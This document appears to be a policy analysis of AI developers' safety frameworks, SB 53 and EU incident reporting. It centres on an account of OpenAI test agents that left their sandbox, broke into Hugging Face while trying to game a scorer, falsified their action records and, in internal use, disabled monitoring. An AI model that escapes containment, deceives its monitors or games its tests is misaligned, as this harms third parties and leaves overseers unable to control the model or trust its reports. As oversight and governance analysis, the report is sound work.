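Google DeepMind's framework set a danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 cut the "2x" and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised in its framework to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and its twelve-item changelog did not list the change.

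Companies made a few changes without even updating the version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework file but kept the label 1.1. The old text covered models that match or exceed the frontier, while the new text covered only those that exceed it.

### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. A year later, in version 2.0, Anthropic promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place at once. Zhu found nothing in the company's account that identified this change. Version 2.2 still included a narrower promise to pause if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security,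 until that security was in place.

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, openly ended this unilateral commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, and it decides for itself whether either applies: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors are containing catastrophic risk and it has not yet matched them.

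The company mainly argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests had not produced the clear warnings it once expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. A pause on such evidence would probably not have persuaded governments or rivals to act. Some of the security the company had envisaged for later models was also more than any single company could provide.

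Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent if-then commitments and led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models had not reached the next danger threshold, because crossing it would have forced a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but wanted to remove the temptation. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding, although an escape clause had always allowed it to loosen its safeguards in some circumstances.

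Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were unhappy at first that Anthropic ended its commitment to pause, but came to support the change on balance. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their paper, argues that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits a high risk and defends the release anyway will draw less public scrutiny, and perhaps less attention from regulators, than breaking a promise to pause would have. They also fear that other companies will drop their own commitments without adopting the new disclosures that Anthropic introduced. If competition prevents one company from keeping its safety measures, they argue, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation that binds all companies.

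Those new disclosures are a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic does not treat as binding, and a risk report every three to six months. The risk reports cover some models used only internally and explain why the company decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund value both disclosures, and prefer an honest account of what Anthropic will do to a promise it would not have kept. But they object that the company still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact. Version 3.0 guarantees outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and Anthropic has redacted information that matters for judging the risk.

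The policy did change the company's behaviour while its demands were manageable. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for weapons without the policy, because the commitment gave people in many departments a reason to cooperate. That is an insider's judgement, but a plausible one, and Anthropic did activate the stronger protections in May 2025. In the same month, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to defend against sophisticated insiders. The next threshold might have required a pause of years, and Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching it.

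The pressure Karnofsky describes also matters for who should do the checking, because a company that interprets its own tests and suffers from a bad result has a reason to find a good one. Anthropic responded by removing the penalty. It could instead have given the decision to someone with no stake in the result, but few outsiders had the expertise yet, and an outside judge would not have solved the problem of competitors.

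SB 53 may do little to hold Anthropic to the commitments that remain in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company calls that policy voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. A court deciding whether Anthropic had broken its framework would therefore probably look to the compliance document, although most public debate has been about the scaling policy. Zhu found four versions listed in the compliance document's changelog, but Anthropic had withdrawn the text of the first three. According to one entry, the company "revised risk tiers" for all four of its risk categories. Without the old text, outsiders cannot check whether the tiers became stricter.

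### How far to trust the figures

Zhu and a set of language models did all the coding. Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's own model, for much of the first pass, and then had further Claude models repeat the work. When two other versions of Claude coded a sample of fifty commitments, they agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced them. On the second question they scored about 0.6, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Agreement among models also can't show that a human reader would have judged the same way.

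Most of these disagreements were over whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, the distinction on which the strict rate depends. Even so, the two models' strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, close to Zhu's 58. The lenient rate is less reliable. It fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The strict rate also depends on how changes are counted, and fell to 49 percent when Zhu grouped them by section of the document.

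The comparison covers only eight revisions by six companies. No similar count exists for other industries' safety documents, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

A silent revision does not show that a company meant to hide anything. Both versions are often public, so a patient reader can compare them. Changelog writers usually describe the themes they had in mind and may overlook dozens of smaller changes. Such omissions don't by themselves explain why weakenings were harder to spot than strengthenings. Zhu suggests that organisations may describe what they add more readily than what they loosen, but some changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

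### A duty to list the changes

The share of material changes that were silent, on the strict reading, did not fall after SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It was 60 percent (92 of 153) in the three revisions completed before then and 67 percent (160 of 239) in the five completed afterwards.

This does not show that the law failed or made matters worse, because the two groups contain different companies and one unusual revision can move the average of a group this small. Microsoft, which had the highest rate, appears only in the later group. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. Companies may also have made different kinds of revision in 2026, partly to meet the new laws.

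SB 53 is also unlikely to help much here for a simpler reason. A company must justify a modified framework, but it can give an excellent reason without listing what it revised. The European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a vague entry might satisfy that too. Microsoft, for example, reported "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" when it moved from discussing improvements every six months to doing so at least every twelve months.

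Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change, state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and make the list easy to check against the text. Microsoft's entry would then have to include the words "from six months to twelve". This should take little work for a company that already knows what it changed. The list would also help auditors, because an auditor who works only from the current framework would treat every earlier weakening as the normal standard.

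A developer could also publish a redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has done this for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. In that version, Anthropic promises to record differences from the previous version in its changelog, but the entry for 3.0 is two sentences long, calling the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and linking to a blog post. Zhu tested a redline on the much smaller move to version 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five, while the written summaries alone left two undisclosed on the strict reading.

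Redlines give a corrected comma the same prominence as a weakened safeguard. For two of the five changes in version 3.1, readers could see that the wording had changed but were not told whether the commitment was now stronger or weaker. A redline of a complete rewrite might show little more than one document crossed out and another inserted. Developers could comply by publishing pages of markings that few people would read, so they would still need to list the material changes.

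Such a list would make weakening visible without preventing it. Meta has already given a clear example in the changelog for version 2 of its framework, where it stated that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Zhu's proposal would require Meta to disclose that change.

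## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026

A complete list of changes would show what a developer has promised, but not whether it keeps the promise while testing a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, learned of one such failure in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent here is a model that carries out a long task by itself, issuing commands to a computer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and that 700 of them joined the attack.

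OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It had not told the models to attack anyone outside the test, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The models were trying to cheat on the test, and had inferred that Hugging Face's servers might hold something useful.

The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never meant to release. SB 53's public reports cover only released models, so under the act the state could learn about the prototype from OpenAI only through the confidential summaries of risk from internal use or through an incident report.

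### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. An event counts if it meets any one of the four parts of the act's definition. The first part concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy of the model.

| What happens | What else the act requires | The July event |
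|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm resulting from it | No reported harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

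The second part depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The listed dangers include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both. But the definition covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in at one company would rarely cause harm near that scale.

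Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He is plainly right about the first three parts of the definition.

The fourth part is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the records evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly assumed would read the records. It is unclear whether deceiving a developer's scoring software counts as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

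The exception for tests covered Northlake's monitoring exercise, but it does not obviously help OpenAI, whose test was designed to bring out hacking skill, not falsified records or an escape. The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue about that for a long time. The investigators published their evidence sixteen days after Snow spoke.

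A later disclosure may fit the fourth part better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI announced it had also found that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so deceptively during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state's public records law does not cover incident reports.

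### What a report would have contained

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OpenAI publicly announced its role on July 21, ten days after the attack began, which was sooner than the 15-day deadline would have required it to tell the state.

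The report would have been short. The section of the act reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack requires the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's first blog post contained more information than that. Members of the public can use the same reporting channel, so Hugging Face could also have filed a report, although at first it would not have known whose agents to name.

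According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The July intrusion gives him a good case. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not happened. These incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the intrusion much better than anything in SB 53.

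A lower threshold also brings in more reports, and an office that had to read about every minor escape from every developer could easily miss a serious one. Singer and colleagues say that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state still has to decide, among other things, how to sort it.

### The European test

In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises those models. The AI Act defines an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

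- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the July event was reportable under the Act. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office.

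The two laws differ more over property damage than over injuries. Under either law, one injured person can be enough if a developer has lost control of its model. For property damage, California requires that a risk measured at more than $1 billion has materialised, whereas the EU requires only that the harm be "serious". A compromised company could therefore meet the European test while falling far short of the Californian one. It is still a matter of judgement whether a break-in that a company stops and repairs counts as serious harm to property.

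The Act requires only that providers report without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines according to the kind of harm. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Where | Kind of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
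| California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code is also clearer than the Act about events like this one, because it names cyberattacks. After its first report, a signatory must send updates until the incident is resolved, and then a final report.

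Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable, because the European definition lists only harms that have already occurred. Suppose one of Northlake's agents leaves its test environment, enters a shipping company's network, and runs out of time before copying or damaging anything. Northlake has learned that its containment doesn't work, which is probably the most useful thing a regulator could know, but it might have nothing to report in Europe. California's definition could also cover an agent that used deception but did no damage, though not one that simply left through an unsecured connection.

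### How the facts became public

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced in mid-July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to KQED, OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days after Hugging Face had shut it down. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21.

The accounts of who noticed the intrusion first are hard to reconcile. OpenAI said in its July 21 statement that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The attorney general's later complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff saw something odd but did not understand what it was. A company that learns what its agents did from their victims does not have working oversight of them. If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, that company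 also has longer after an incident to report it than a company that was monitoring its agents.

At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the intrusion, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post, according to Fortune (2026). At a security conference on August 5, OpenAI staff described the agents' shared message board. On August 26, OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a 91-page analysis, Fortune reported.

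That analysis is the closest thing in this case to an audit. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, once to answer questions about how it had put the data together and run more experiments, and once to provide fuller records after they had pointed out gaps. They obtained about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

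OpenAI said in July that its models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues corrected this account after examining the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The correction matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the solutions would not have removed the motive.

OpenAI decided what the team could examine. The scope covered June 26 to July 13, although almost all the records came from July 7 or later. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its handling of the investigation and its planned repairs. The team also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The team could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's managers had missed warnings.

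OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the team to publish thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than a hundred. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because readers at least know whether the investigators felt silenced.

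Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their findings and praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data on request. Still, their concern reflects the dependence on access that Brundage and colleagues identified as a weakness of private auditing. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

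### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

Five days before those reports came out, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the act. The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, so that models could not bypass a company's internal controls.

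The first proposal would address a gap, since it covers conduct that "could" compromise a third party's confidential information and so would not depend on how many people were injured. But it is narrow, because OpenAI limited it to conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls. It would not cover an agent that broke into its own developer's systems or switched off its own monitor, though the cybersecurity proposal might make such an event less likely. A duty to monitor also produces evidence inside the company, and the state would know no more than it did in July unless the law also required developers to hand over what they found.

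*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports chief executive Darren Kimura's objection that large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors. The rules could therefore protect OpenAI's lead. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power, and caused great cost and delay to its research. It therefore has an obvious interest in rules that place the same burden on its rivals.

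The objection is a good reason to look closely at whom the duty would cover, but a weaker reason to reject the duty. Lawmakers could apply it only to large developers, as they did with most of SB 53, or tie it to how well a model can hack. Exempting a small company that tests a dangerous model would shift the burden to whichever business its agents broke into. Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois took a different approach in September, calling the event a "warning shot" and asking the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

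### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and that its testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer.

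The first accusation concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, the company failed to follow its own internal policies, and in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The second accusation is public nuisance, which allows a state to act against conduct that threatens a whole community. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state cites fears for power grids, hospitals, emergency infrastructure and financial institutions.

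The complaint also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In late July, the company had written publicly of "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services, and said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both statements could be true, because most of these incidents may have been minor and OpenAI could have found many of them later, but outsiders can't tell from the total alone.

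Bonta's office says it struggled to get much more. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that the company repeatedly obstructed the state's investigations. Even an official who can demand documents may therefore have to go to court for them, months after the event.

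The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, both much older than any AI statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful as well as misleading business practices, so the attorney general could use it to sue over a breach of another law, including SB 53. The complaint's introduction instead presents OpenAI's failure to follow its own policies as evidence that its public statements were misleading.

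There are probably two reasons to prefer the older laws. First, SB 53 provides for fines, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from the practices at issue. Second, SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk. A case under that ban over what OpenAI told the public might have been weaker, because the company could answer that a break-in at one company falls far below the act's threshold, which also exempted it from filing a report.

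OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. The objection has some merit. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and Johnson notes that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be dangerous, and his reply does not address the charge that OpenAI described its own safeguards inaccurately. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents, and said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

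### Did disclosure fail?

California's own officials said that the channel the state had created for reporting dangerous AI incidents did not cover the best-known incident of its first year. This is the plainest fact in the case supporting the view that disclosure failed. According to Constantin, the channel did not cover the Anthropic and Meta escapes either.

The missing report probably did little harm in the case of the Hugging Face attack itself, because the victim was a technology company able to detect an intrusion and willing to publish what it found, and OpenAI admitted its role within days. Missing reports matter more for the other losses of control, most of which had no such victim to describe them. If the complaint is right about the weeks before July, a reporting rule that covered escapes without injuries might have given the state several warnings before the attack, though the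 state would have needed staff able to recognise them.

Published promises were partly effective, because the state could compare what OpenAI had said with what it had done and sue the company over the difference. The deception claim depends on public assurances, and a company that had said nothing about its safeguards would be harder to accuse of lying about them. But the nuisance claim doesn't require a promise, and the assurances in the complaint's introduction are not tied to anything SB 53 made OpenAI publish. A reader of the promises also could not have discovered that the promised containment was failing, which came to light only through the break-in.

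The suit may also lead companies to disclose less. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report the company published a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Advocates of transparency want candid publications like these, and they are now evidence against OpenAI. SB 53 stops a large developer from withdrawing its safety framework altogether, but it doesn't require anyone to publish awkward research or to invite METR in for six days.

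The first reading seems stronger. But a longer list of reportable incidents would fix only part of the failure, because a developer that expects a lawsuit has good reason to keep its incident reports as short as the law allows.

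## Anthropic's research speed-up: company report, outside assessment and stock market filing

A developer about to sell shares has a reason to disclose more about its risks, because buyers can sue over what it leaves out. Anthropic was in that position in the autumn of 2026, when outsiders were trying to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They got three accounts: Anthropic's August risk report, METR's assessment after eleven weeks with the company's data, and the documents Anthropic filed before its stock market listing.

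The speed-up matters for safety because a model that helps build its successor leaves less time to test that successor. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for it. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

The risk report Anthropic published on August 14 was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company again rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is found noticeably less conviction behind the rating because Anthropic's best tests had become too easy for its models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also disclosed an internal model it had no plans to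 release, which appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily, since SB 53 requires no public report on such a model.

Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had accelerated its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in a private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

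The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, and so was Northlake's "rare". But a reader who sees "not yet" will imagine a gap wider than 0.03, and won't guess that the company thought it might already have passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February. In May, METR (2026) found that that report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey of its model's users that had problems with sample size and framing.

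Outsiders could have got some of the way with public figures. Anthropic had announced that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and in July METR (2026) worked out what this implied for a researcher's total output. Suppose that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that the other half of the job has not sped up at all. A standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, then gives:

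$$8^{0.5} \times 1^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

All the formulas METR used gave a speed-up of more than two times. They assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. They also measure how fast researchers work, and models may not improve at the same rate because experiments still require computing power.

### METR's eleven weeks

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

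The most useful material was probably the benchmark scores of unreleased models and the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including these models rebuts the argument that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who sees only released models can still make that argument. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and, as Brinsa notes, did not ask to.

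The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
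| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 1.4 figure does not fit easily with the headline claim. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The exercise also covers only "well-specified tasks", meaning those with clear answers. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result may not carry over to messier work.

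METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI by itself would have multiplied it by about 1.7. The figures are uncertain and close to two, so careful people could put the company on either side of its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues', read their report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

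### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

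Companies had redacted little from earlier reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. However, those reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report. The November team saw far more information useful to competitors, so Anthropic had far more to remove. Deeper access may mean that an assessor learns more while readers see a smaller share of it.

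Every way of analysing the benchmark scores showed some acceleration, and even the lowest estimate was 1.1 times the old pace. The claim that the pace has doubled is less certain and rests partly on trust in METR. The assessors said they had seen more persuasive evidence than they could publish, but that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither they nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it.

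Future progress is the hardest part to judge from the published text. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) counted nine safety risk factors in it, six of them about AI itself. Those six included weapons development, autonomous behaviour and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly.

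Anthropic then amended the filing, and by November 3 Rijo (2026) had reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amended version contained new material on AI safety. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in that version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for faster research. METR's assessment followed on November 5. In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had determined "that we have met this threshold". It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

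One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

| Document | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, August 14 | The speed-up so far | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
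| METR's assessment, November 5 | Improvement on well-specified tasks since October 2025 | About twice the earlier pace |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, November 9 | One model | Threshold not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| Second amended prospectus, November 10 | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Threshold met |

The August report alone would have left a reader three months behind, which may matter a good deal on this question. The prospectus alone would have given them the latest conclusion but very little of the evidence.

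### What a prospectus adds

Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the safety framework that SB 53 requires. By contrast, the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought a company's shares sue if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim roughly the difference between what they paid, up to the offer price, and what the shares are worth when they sue. The company can reduce the sum by proving that something else caused the fall in value.

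Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If the shares fell 10 percent below the offer price because of something the company had concealed, buyers could claim up to about $8 billion, whereas the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The word "material" limits what a company must disclose. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable investor would very likely consider important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh how likely they are against how large they would be. An engineered epidemic would count as material if it could bankrupt the company. It might not count if it harmed other people but never led to a lawsuit, a ban or lost sales.

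Suppose Northlake sells shares at $50 and hides the nine cases its monitor missed. If the news comes out and the price falls to $40, buyers can claim up to $10 a share. If the price instead rises to $60 because investors are impressed that the model could evade a monitor, buyers have no loss to claim. Either way, the people the model endangered have no claim under this law.

An investor could easily see a doubled pace of research at Anthropic as a reason to buy. Mowshowitz sees recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. Securities law would punish Anthropic for exaggerating the speed-up to investors as well as for hiding it.

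The law may still have made the company's wording more candid. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as merely possible when it had already materialised, so a company that believes it has met a threshold has a strong reason to stop writing "may". METR's assessment, published five days before, could have had the same effect, and outsiders cannot separate the two influences. The new wording would also be hard to challenge because it is a judgement about future models, and an investor would probably have to show that Anthropic did not believe it or had left out facts that undermined it.

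Nobody in this system has to check the safety evidence beforehand. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The banks that sell the shares have a reason to ask questions, because investors can sue them too unless they investigated reasonably. But bankers are not AI evaluators, and they look for whatever could affect the share price.

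### Looking for a market response

All three accounts came out before Anthropic's shares traded on an exchange, so the usual way to measure a market reaction, comparing the share price just before and just after the news, was not possible.

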